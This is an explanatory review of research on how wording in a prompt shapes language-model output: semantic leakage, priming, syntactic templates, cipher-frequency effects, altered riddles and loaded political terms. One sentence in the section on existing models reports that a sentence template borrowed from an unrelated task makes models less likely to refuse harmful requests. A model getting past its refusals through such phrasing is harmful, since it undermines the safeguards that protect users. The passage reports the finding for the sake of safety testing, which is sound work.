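In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested whether small models leak less, since they may not have learned the associations that leakage requires. Smilga gave four instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 the original 109 prompts and 720 new ones about colours.

| Qwen2.5 model | Original prompts: BERTScore / SentenceBERT | Colour prompts: BERTScore / SentenceBERT |
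|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 69.3% / 77.5% | 60.7% / 61.2% |
| 1.5B | 75.2% / 79.4% | 71.8% / 69.6% |
| 3B | 83.0% / 73.9% | 77.4% / 80.3% |
| 7B | 74.8% / 80.6% | 73.4% / 66.4% |

The smallest model had the lowest rate in three of the four columns, but the rates don't rise steadily with size. The 3B model often repeated the prompt word itself. After a sentence about a cake with tangerine orange icing, it described the candles as "tangerine orange" too. This looks more like contextual entrainment than semantic leakage, although the Leak-Rate counts both. It also counts repetition that makes sense, as when the prompt describes a house painted green and the continuation mentions a green house.

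The smallest models had low leakage rates because they tended to continue a sentence in the same way whatever colour came before it. In one case, a woman saw a tree in the yard in every continuation, whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. Identical continuations score 50%, so a model that makes little use of the first sentence looks resistant to leakage. Smilga concludes that leakage is a by-product of associations that also make text richer and more responsive to its context, and that it isn't always a fault.

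In the colour prompts, literal meanings seem to leak less reliably from names and idioms than from words in ordinary use. Averaged over the four models, the BERTScore rate was 74.3% when a colour in the prompt influenced something other than a colour, such as an occupation, and 64.0% when a name or set phrase, such as "Ivory" or "rose-colored glasses", influenced the choice of a colour. The second figure is based on only 60 prompts.

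The mood of an irrelevant sentence can also carry over into what a model writes next. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) put cheerful, neutral or unpleasant sentences before unfinished ones. Given "She received an angry phone call. The painting reveals", a small Llama model continued with a dark secret about the woman's husband. Unpleasant sentences had more effect than cheerful ones. Within a model family, larger models carried over less of the mood, whereas Smilga's larger models tended to leak more meaning. However, the two studies used different scores. Köprü and colleagues used a sentiment classifier, partly because they doubt that the similarity between a single word and a whole sentence is well defined.

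### Priming tests before "semantic leakage"

Gonen and colleagues describe leakage as "a phenomenon never discussed before", though they compare it with semantic priming in people, where the word "bread" speeds up recognition of "butter". Researchers had tested language models for priming several years earlier, but the paper's discussion of related work omits these tests.

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, used 2,112 sets of three words that psychologists had tested on people: a target, a related word and an unrelated word. They put either the related or the unrelated word before a sentence with a gap, as in "airplane. I want to become a ___", and measured the probability of the target, "pilot". Their measure was

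facilitation = log₂ [ P(target | related word, sentence) / P(target | unrelated word, sentence) ]

A facilitation of 1 means that "airplane" makes "pilot" twice as probable as "table" does. Unlike the Leak-Rate, facilitation measures the size of the effect. It also controls for the effect of adding a word, since both versions add one.

The related word helped most when the rest of the sentence gave little indication of what belonged in the gap. When the sentence already pointed to one answer, the related word often made that answer less likely. For example, with "meteorite" in front of "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", BERT-large gave "bacon" a probability of 78%. With "pork" in front, "bacon" dropped out of the top five, and "eggs" came first with 20%. Many answers fit "His favorite food is", so prompts of this kind are likely to show the strongest leakage.

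Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, used priming to mislead BERT-large. They put a wrong word, which they call a misprime, and a question mark before facts that the model had completed correctly. For example, it completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". The table shows how far accuracy fell from 100% on their largest set of facts, with examples of each kind of misprime.

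| Text before "Munich is located in" | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| A random word: Dinosaurs? | 22.1 |
| The answer to another question of the same type: Somalia? | 48.3 |
| A wrong answer that BERT already found likely: Prussia? | 59.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 41.2 |

In most of the examples that Kassner and Schütze print, the model repeats the misprime as its answer. But some also show a meaning carrying over. BERT's top answers to "Lexus is owned by" were Toyota, Renault and Nissan. With "Microsoft?" in front, they were Microsoft, Google and Toyota. Google is not in the prompt, so adding "Microsoft" must have made a related company a more likely answer, as well as Microsoft itself.

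The effect has also been found in models that generate text, unlike BERT, which fills in gaps. Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, gave eight models, including GPT-2 and GPT-J, sentences from experiments on human readers. In one, a man hits a tree while mountain biking and is glad he was wearing his "helmet". "Dirt" and "table" are equally absurd endings, but only "dirt" is related to mountain biking. The models almost always gave the related absurd word a higher probability than the unrelated one, and readers' brain responses show the same pattern. None of these models was instruction-tuned, so learning to predict text is enough to produce the effect.

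The claim of novelty is therefore too strong. By 2022 researchers knew that a related word shifts a model's predictions even when the result makes no sense. Gonen and colleagues named the effect and added a way to score finished answers. They also showed that the shift is large enough to change what widely used chat models write, and that instruction tuning tends to increase it.

### Is the model guessing at someone's character?

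One defence of the model is that it is making a reasonable guess about a person. A man who likes koalas might be vegetarian, and one who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus. These are poor guesses, but the model has to write something, and the prompt provides no better evidence.

In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this by attaching the prompt word to somebody else. They wrote 246 prompts in three versions:

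- He likes koalas. His favorite food is
- Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is
- Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is

In the third version, where the koalas are Henry's and the dinner is Michael's, all nine models still had Leak-Rates above 50%. Four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. These results suggest that the leakage isn't explained by the model building up a picture of one person, because then Henry's koalas should have no influence on Michael's dinner. The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of four small open models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

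A few of the 2024 prompts had already attached the word to one person and asked about another. GPT-4o wrote that a cinema lover's nephew "was accused of pirating movies", and Llama 2 7B-chat gave a man who likes tigers a father who works "as a tiger in a zoo". The new study does this in every prompt and keeps the rest of the prompt constant, which makes its evidence much stronger.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a word's presence in the prompt is enough to cause leakage, and that leakage does not come from building a profile of one person. Their result shows that such a profile isn't necessary, but profiles could still contribute, because more than one thing could lead a model to write "eucalyptus". The result also doesn't show that the four models were more strongly affected in the third version, because the Leak-Rate measures how often answers move closer, not how far.

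### Everything in a short text may be relevant

Another inference would still hold if the names were changed. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant, and *Discourse over Discourse* (2023) explains that this leads them to expect successive utterances to be related. Someone who reads "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" will assume that the writer put these sentences together for a reason, and a food connected with koalas would provide one.

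A model that has learned this from human writing could give the same answer without inferring anything about Michael, just by predicting that the text will be coherent. That prediction may even be stronger with two people, because the sentence about Henry is pointless unless it bears on what follows. The test with names therefore can't rule out this explanation. Chen and colleagues used short prompts because a longer text contains many other words that could influence the answer, but their shortness also makes it reasonable to treat every detail as relevant. The model may also recognise a kind of text, such as a children's story, in which such echoes are normal.

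The same reading fits some of the longer answers Gonen and colleagues collected. When asked for a story about a child named Coral, GPT-4o set it in a coastal town, with seashells and friendly crabs. Many human authors would do the same, because names in stories often mean something. When a user asked for a recipe and said they wanted to use a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. A pan's colour doesn't affect what to cook in it, but the user did choose to mention it.

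It would be more informative to tell the model that a word should have no influence and see whether it has one anyway. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) came close to this. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories and guessed which one went with the word, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

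No story contained the secret word, but the guesses were still right 64% to 79% of the time for five of the seven models, including 78% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". The guesses were right less than half the time for GPT-5.4 (42%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%), which suggests that their stories tended to move away from the word.

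The researchers also ran a version without secrecy, in which the prompt gave the model a word and then asked for a story. For four of the five models tested this way, the guesses were right at least 97% of the time. This is unsurprising, because a writer given a word and asked for a story will naturally take the word as the theme. Models told to keep the word secret had no such reason to use it, but it still influenced their stories. For Opus, the secrecy instruction made no measurable difference.

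This is the best evidence that leakage involves more than a sensible assumption about relevance. It isn't proof, because an instruction not to mention violins makes violins important in a way that a passing remark about koalas does not. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models told to avoid a concept produced texts closer to it in meaning than texts written from prompts that never mentioned it.

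The secret had no detectable effect on short jokes. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. This fits the earlier finding about BERT, because an association has little effect when a model strongly prefers one answer. Holtzman and West also found no leakage in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, but a great deal in one with 70 billion. This seems to conflict with Smilga's results, in which even a model with half a billion weights leaked. However, the tasks were very different, and by default each model also did the guessing, so a small model's low score could mean it was bad at guessing.

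### Gender associations from the surroundings

Chen and colleagues then asked whether stereotypes spread in the same way. Researchers usually test for gender bias by attaching the stereotyped thing to a person, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store", and asking for the person's gender. Chen and colleagues compared these direct prompts with indirect ones, in which the thing was only part of the surroundings, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". They used 124 shops, occupations, sports and other things with a female or male association. For the control prompts, they replaced each of these with something generic, as in "Someone was walking down the street".

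The indirect prompts included places that someone passed, advertisements, news stories and overheard conversations. Across the nine models, female-associated things in these prompts raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over female and male associations, the indirect prompts shifted answers 73% as much as the direct ones did.

For the four base models, the researchers also measured the shift before asking any question. They gave the model only the sentence about the shop and compared the probabilities of female and male words, such as "She" and "He", as the next token:

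shift = log(female / male after the test sentence) − log(female / male after the control sentence)

They reversed the sign for male-associated things, so a positive number always means a shift towards the stereotype. The average shift was 0.81 for direct prompts and 0.66 for indirect ones. In natural logarithms, a shift of 0.81 multiplies the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2, and 0.66 by about 1.9. The indirect shift was 81% of the direct one on average, ranging from 63% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 92% for Mistral 7B.

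In this measurement, the models favoured the stereotyped pronoun even though they weren't asked for the person's gender. This answers one version of the relevance objection, which is that someone asked for a person's gender after reading about a cosmetics store may reasonably suppose that the store is meant as a clue.

Most nurses are women, so "Someone works as a nurse" is evidence about gender, although Chen and colleagues treat even the direct prompts as uninformative. Some of the indirect prompts are also weak evidence, because companies target online advertisements, and the people who see one for a cosmetics store may be mostly women. Still, "Someone read a news story about a nurse" should change a guess about gender much less than "Someone works as a nurse" does. Overall, the models' guesses changed nearly as much after the indirect prompts as after the direct ones, which suggests that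 the models were responding mainly to the association and much less to its value as evidence.

The control sentences do not match the others perfectly, which affects the separate figures for female- and male-associated things. In the indirect prompts, things with no gender association, such as a coffee shop, also moved the models slightly towards female words, by 0.11 to 0.23. Part of the effect of female-associated things may therefore come from replacing the control sentence with any specific detail. The same shift towards female words would make the effect of male-associated things look smaller than it is. For Qwen, that effect was only 0.08 in the indirect prompts, compared with 0.81 for female-associated things. Averaging the two directions largely cancels this shift, so the 81% figure is more reliable than the separate ones.

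## Sentence patterns and familiar tasks

Associations can also form around units larger than a word. A model may learn that a sentence pattern usually goes with a certain subject, or that a kind of question usually has a certain kind of answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second prompt is nonsense, but its words are the same parts of speech in the same order.

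A syntactic template is a frequent sequence of parts of speech, regardless of the words that fill it. According to Shaib and colleagues, a template can act as a misleading cue to a subject area when

P(template | subject area) is much greater than P(template)

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the ratio used in PMI, but for a template and a subject area instead of two words. The Paris example doesn't show that a model uses such a link, because "Paris" and "France" also appear together very often. The researchers needed sentences whose templates they controlled.

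### Teaching a model to link form and subject

The researchers took pairs such as Paris and France from a database of facts derived from Wikipedia, and wrote a separate template for each kind of fact, such as country or genre. They worded the templates to state only that the two things were associated, because a phrase like "is located in" would have revealed that the answer was a place. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 examples.

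To find out what the models had learned, the researchers wrote each test prompt in five variants. They also tested the models across areas, for instance by using the genre template to ask for a country. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned model with 13 billion weights. The examples all use the country template.

| Variant | Example | Trained area | Across areas |
|---|---|---|---|
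| Exact: the training wording | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym: similar words, same template | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym: opposite words, same template | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent: random words, same template | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.13 | 0.24 |
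| Paraphrase: same meaning, new template | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The antonym prompts are meant to reverse the meaning of the training sentences, so a model that followed the meaning should answer them differently from the synonym prompts. This model gave the trained answer equally often to both. The two kinds of prompt share a subject and a sentence pattern, so the model was probably relying on one or both.

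Accuracy on the exact wording fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another area. If the model had relied on the subject alone, recalling a memorised pair such as Paris and France, the template would not have mattered. Memorised pairs therefore can't explain the whole result, although they may explain why accuracy across areas stayed far above chance.

The disfluent prompts are harder to reconcile with the paper's account. They follow the same template as the others, yet the model got only 13% of them right. Shaib and colleagues suggest that the model turns to meaning when a sentence isn't fluent. The model may instead have learned a pattern of particular words in particular positions. The synonym and antonym examples keep "is", "to" and "a" in their original places, while the disfluent one keeps only "to". If the model did learn such a pattern, these small words matter more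 than the parts of speech.

The antonym test also has a weakness. In the country example, the two reversals in "lack a detachment" cancel out and leave something close to the original meaning. The antonym version of another template, which says that the subject "rarely connects to" the object, is a better test.

It is also unclear whether the models made mistakes across areas. All the training sentences were deliberately vague, so the template was the only clue to which fact the researchers wanted. When the 7-billion-weight model read "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", it answered "province", and the researchers marked this wrong because they expected "Spain". But they had always used that template to ask what kind of thing the subject was, so "province" was a sensible reply. The experiment shows that models readily learn to use form as a signal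 of subject, but not how much they rely on form when ordinary text gives them better clues.

Larger models relied on the template about as much as smaller ones. With the exact wording, accuracy fell across areas by 0.51 in the smallest model, 0.41 in the middle one and 0.54 in the largest. The largest was better at paraphrases within the trained area, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.53 for the smallest.

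### Tests on existing models

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they had not trained. They used FlanV2, a collection of instruction-following training examples made by putting existing data sets into fixed templates. They didn't know which templates each model had learned to link with which tasks, so they used its answers as a guide. If a model answered an item correctly with a template, they counted the template as belonging to the trained area for that item. Otherwise, they counted it as coming from another area. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. On a test of whether tweets are positive or negative, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy was 0.85 with templates counted as belonging to the trained area and 0.48 with the others. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.69 and 0.36.

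This way of sorting the templates would produce a gap even if models never linked form with subject. A model that gets an item wrong with one template will probably also get it wrong with a near-synonym of that template, whatever caused the first mistake. The gap therefore shows that answers depend on wording, but it is weak evidence of why. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because OLMo 2 was the only model they could confirm had trained on this data.

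A model that has instead memorised the examples should answer them equally well with any template. Llama 4 Maverick came close to this on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 0.84 with the first group of templates and 0.81 with the second. The researchers also found that a template from an unrelated task can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so safety tests should vary sentence structure as well as topic.

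### Structural priming

A sentence pattern can also affect a model's output when it isn't linked to a subject area. People who have just read "The girl gave the boy the ball" are more likely to say "The baker gave the lady the cake" than "The baker gave the cake to the lady". Psychologists call this tendency to reuse a sentence pattern "structural priming". It resembles the priming between related words described earlier.

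Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, measured it in GPT-2 large and several models with 7 billion weights. They compared the probability of a target sentence after an earlier sentence, the prime, with the same structure and after one with the alternative structure:

priming effect = log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with the other structure)

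The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If a target sentence has a log-probability of −20.0 after the matching prime and −20.7 after the other, the effect is 0.7. With natural logarithms, the matching prime makes the sentence about twice as probable.

When the prime and target shared no words and had no related words, priming was often uneven between the two structures. Only 26% to 38% of items, depending on the model, showed priming for both. Part of this imbalance comes from the measure. Both versions of the target begin "The baker gave the", and the formula compares the same two primes in reverse order for each structure, so any gain for one structure on those words is an equal loss for the other. When the researchers counted only the words from where the two versions diverge, the scores were less strongly opposed.

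Shared words made priming stronger and more balanced, and best predicted its size. Even a shared "the" or "to" had a strong effect, whereas structural priming in people does not depend on repeating such words. Some of what looks like a preference for a structure may therefore be closer to contextual entrainment.

Repetition can't explain everything, though, because rarer primes had stronger effects. Jumelet and colleagues measured how surprising each prime was as its negative log-probability, and found that priming increased with surprise for both structures. Primes also had more influence when they used a verb in a structure it doesn't usually take. An unusual construction in a prompt should therefore affect the next sentence more than a common one.

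People's speech and writing show this too. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that models learned it from human text, but recommend checking this by training models on text with known properties. Together, their predictors explained only about a quarter of the variation in priming. They tested only one pair of English structures, and measured the probability models assigned to supplied sentences, not how often models chose a structure when writing freely.

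### Common and rare tasks

How often a whole task appears in the training text also matters. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Embers of Autoregression* with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode a message, the reader moves each letter back by the same number of places, and the method is the same for every shift.

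People use some of the 25 shifts more often than others. Many writers in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. These were the three most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 news sentences with each shift. They told the models which shift to use and gave an example.

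GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It got at least half right with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with every uncommon shift. GPT-3.5 got 21% right with a shift of 13 and none with any other. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 could also decode a shift of 2, so difficulty can't explain these results. GPT-4 had apparently learned a few ciphers well without learning a general method it could apply directly. The researchers did not ask it to work step by step, which might have helped.

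How often a shift appears in C4 doesn't predict the exact order of GPT-4's accuracy across shifts. A shift of 13 was by far the most common there, but GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text contained a different mix of documents. Forum posts mostly use a shift of 13, while texts that explain ciphers tend to use 1 or 3.

They found similar gaps in other tasks. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which C4 mentions about 150 times less often. Frequency is a more likely explanation than difficulty, even though most people also find reverse order harder. C4 mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, with 82% and 80% accuracy. The evidence is still a correlation, and it relies on counts from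 C4 as a substitute for GPT-4's training data.

### Likely and unlikely answers

Even when the task stays the same, a model does better if the correct answer is a probable piece of text. McCoy and colleagues tested this with three sets of sentences, all encoded with a shift of 13:

- Likely: Are they now building a bridge of their own?
- Less likely: Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?
- Unlikely: Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?

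The second set of sentences was made by replacing words in the first with improbable ones of the same length, and the third by shuffling the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones. A sentence's probability should make no difference, because each coded message has exactly one correct answer.

Bayes' rule helps explain why it does:

P(answer | coded text) is proportional to P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

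The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how probable the answer is as ordinary text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the second factor wouldn't matter. A model that decodes imperfectly gives some wrong answers a fit slightly above zero, so a wrong answer that is a common phrase can score higher than the correct one.

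In one test, the researchers changed the last word of the likely sentence above from "own" to "owl" before encoding it, and GPT-4 decoded it as "own". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" at that point in ordinary text:

| Quality of decoding | Fit of "owl" | Fit of "own" | Resulting probability of "own" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 0.9 | 0.05 | 98% |
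| Much better | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 36% |

In the second case, the model favours the correct word only because its decoding is a hundred times more precise. Across all the sentences the researchers altered this way, both GPT models produced the familiar version more often than the correct one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that systems trained to predict text should behave as if they carried out this calculation, not that they actually do.

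The rule also fits what GPT-4 did with ciphers it could hardly decode. If a model can get almost no information from the coded letters, its output should depend on how probable the answer is as ordinary text. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 sometimes answered with a famous quotation, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

Other errors came from words in the instructions. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a decision and the political climate as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so its frequency can't explain the mistake. The prompt was about ciphers and decoding, so this looks like semantic leakage in a task with only one correct answer.

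### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early test of whether training a model to reason removes these effects. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it to work through a problem before answering. The same research team tested a preview version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) and found much higher accuracy. On shift ciphers, o1 decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. But this gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38.

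The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on both, although scores near 100% could have hidden a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting it alphabetically than in reverse. When the correct answers were improbable sentences, o1 was better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

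Even when o1 was about as accurate on the rare version of a task as on the common one, it sometimes reasoned for longer. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, which people rarely use. It also used more tokens for rare ciphers, but not for the rare versions of the three other tasks. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could affect o1 as it writes each step of its reasoning, or when it chooses between lines of reasoning. They couldn't check, because OpenAI showed users only the final answer and the number of tokens.

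A later reasoning model had almost no trouble with rare ciphers. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on all 25 shifts with a short prompt for step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 98.4%, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 44.2% for Llama 3.1 405B. Since 22 of the 25 shifts are uncommon, o3-mini can't have done much worse on rare shifts than on common ones. However, each message was a single seven-letter word chosen to be probable, so the test can't show whether o3-mini would also decode improbable sentences reliably.

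*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) is closer to a test of improbable answers. It compared questions about complex sentences that describe plausible and implausible events. On hard questions about sentences at the sixth level of complexity, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones, removing a small advantage for plausible sentences. But Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences, so better reasoning doesn't always make a model rely less on plausibility.

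Familiar puzzles provide another test, because a small change can make the well-known answer wrong. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that the literal answer is correct. They altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

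| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick. People usually gave the literal answer to the same questions, even though a question that ends with "How is this possible?" suggests a trick.

To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that the wrong answers came from the memorised text, because a general weakness at riddles would have hurt both versions. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though the drop was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of them used its reasoning mode, and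 the prompt asked for only a one-sentence explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how much reasoning would have helped.

Earlier results suggest that reasoning doesn't always solve the problem. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that eleven models were nearly perfect on 25 classic logic puzzles but did worse than people on altered versions. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivially easy, yet every model did much better on the originals. The models included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason before answering.

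Reasoning can even lead a model back to the familiar problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example based on the classic puzzle in which a pair of rabbits breeds and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without reasoning answered correctly. The reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual growth.

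## Framing terms and loaded wording

People who ask about the same thing often describe it differently. A framing term presents a matter in a particular light, such as "tax relief" for "tax cut", and whole sentences can do the same. Researchers have tested four kinds of change, which the pairs below illustrate:

| What changes | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| A loaded term | Should undocumented migrants get free healthcare? | Should illegal immigrants get free healthcare? |
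| Gain or loss | Of 600 people, 200 are saved for certain. | Of 600 people, 400 die for certain. |
| A presupposition | Did the new law reduce crime? | Why did the new law reduce crime? |
| Dialect | A person who says "He is usually working when I call" is | A person who says "He be working when I call" is |

Some versions match more closely than others. "Why did the new law reduce crime?" presupposes that crime fell, so the best answer may be to reject the question. The two sentences in the dialect pair mean the same thing because "be" marks a habit in African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

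### Wording as evidence about the source

The main explanation researchers propose is that wording is evidence of where a text comes from. Campaigners on opposite sides of a debate use different words for the same people and policies, so a loaded term helps predict the rest of the text. A model trained to predict text should therefore continue as a writer who uses that term would.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed the mathematics for a different purpose. They wanted to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples, as when GPT-3 reads the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". They assumed that every training document has a hidden type, which they call a concept, and that the model averages its predictions over the possible types:

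p(answer | prompt) = sum over types of p(answer | type, prompt) × p(type | prompt)

The second factor follows from Bayes' rule. A type becomes more probable if its documents often contain the words in the prompt.

Suppose that a model's training text about migration came in equal amounts from a campaign for tighter borders and a refugee charity, with these invented probabilities:

| | Border campaign | Refugee charity |
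|---|---|---|
| The writer uses "illegal immigrants" | 90% | 10% |
| The writer uses "undocumented migrants" | 10% | 90% |
| The article opposes free healthcare | 80% | 10% |

After "illegal immigrants", the probability of a campaign article is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 90%. The probability that the text will oppose free healthcare is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10%, or 73%. After "undocumented migrants", the probability of a campaign article is only 10%, and the probability of opposition is 17%. The choice of term changes the probability of opposition by 56 percentage points, although it has no effect within either type of article.

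Xie and colleagues proved that as a prompt gains examples, the wrong document types become exponentially less probable, provided that the types differ enough. Their proof assumes that the model reproduces the statistics of its training text exactly and that documents follow a simplified statistical process. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), later work dropped some of the restrictive assumptions. Xie and colleagues did not study loaded terms, so using their account to explain framing extends it beyond what they proved.

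Direct association between words is a simpler explanation. "Illegal" often appears near words such as "deport" and "crime", so it might raise their logits whoever seems to be writing. Either explanation can produce the 73% and 17% above, but they predict different results if the prompt starts by identifying the text as part of the charity's newsletter. If the term matters only as evidence about the source, the probability of opposition stays at 10% with either term. A direct link strong enough to cause the original difference would multiply the odds of opposition by about 13, raising the probability from 10% to about 59%. A small remaining shift would be harder to interpret, because the model might still give some probability to other sources despite the label.

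### Training models on known sources

Another way to separate the explanations is to give a model a source and a subject that never appeared together in its training data. Joshi, Rando and colleagues did this in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), using small transformers trained on arithmetic. Each equation began with a letter for its source, and each of four operators had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction. The researchers randomly chose one meaning of each operator to count as true. In training, sources A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only three.

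In one version of the training text, A and B nearly always used the true meanings and C nearly always used the false ones. The model generalized from this to the fourth operator, giving mostly true answers for G, which had been truthful on the other three, and mostly false answers for D, which had not. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about a different pair of operators, and no clear pattern appeared.

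G and the fourth operator had never appeared together, so the model can't have learned G's answers from examples of the pair. It had grouped sources that behaved alike and applied one member's habits to another. The two versions differed only in the training text, so this is good evidence that the text caused the grouping, but weaker evidence of anything as elaborate as Bayesian inference. Sources with similar habits might just end up with similar weights, as interchangeable words do early in training. The experiment also identified the source with an explicit letter, whereas a reader of ordinary text has to infer it from the style.

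Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on web text, with each document preceded by its web domain for the first 90% of training. They then tested the model's common knowledge with and without a domain in front of the questions. It scored 54.7% with no domain, 60.9% with the domain of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

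The ordinary model barely responded to such cues. When the researchers invented a suitable domain for each of ten tests, its average score rose from 55.7% to 55.8%, while the score of the model trained with domains rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. Wikipedia's domain made both models' text less toxic, but it had more effect on the model trained with domains. Training text therefore affects how strongly a model responds to a source label, although Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. Direct association could also explain any benefit from the invented domains. No training document came from "factquizmaster", for example, so any benefit from it must have come from the words in the name or from similar domains.

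Ordinary training text seldom has such labels, and without them models may learn to recognise sources by style. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compared models trained on artificial languages with and without labels. When the prompt was short, the models trained without labels were better at inferring a document's hidden properties. With longer prompts, both groups did about equally well. This fits the idea that a model can infer the type of text from a few loaded words.

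### Loaded terms and premises in political questions

In *Framing the Narrative*, the largest recent test of loaded terms, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models questions about ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. To test terms, they asked the same question using each side's terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". To test premises, they wrote separate questions that assumed something favourable to one side, for example that immigration puts pressure on public services or that it helps the economy grow.

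They scored every answer on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant more support for the side they had labelled "pro". The table shows how much higher the answers scored with pro-side wording than with anti-side wording.

| What changed | Seven open-weight models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, multiple choice | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.16 to 1.01 |
| Terms, free text | 0.27 to 0.92 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
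| Premises, multiple choice | 0.37 to 1.26 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
| Premises, free text | 1.02 to 2.21 | 0.70 to 1.79 |

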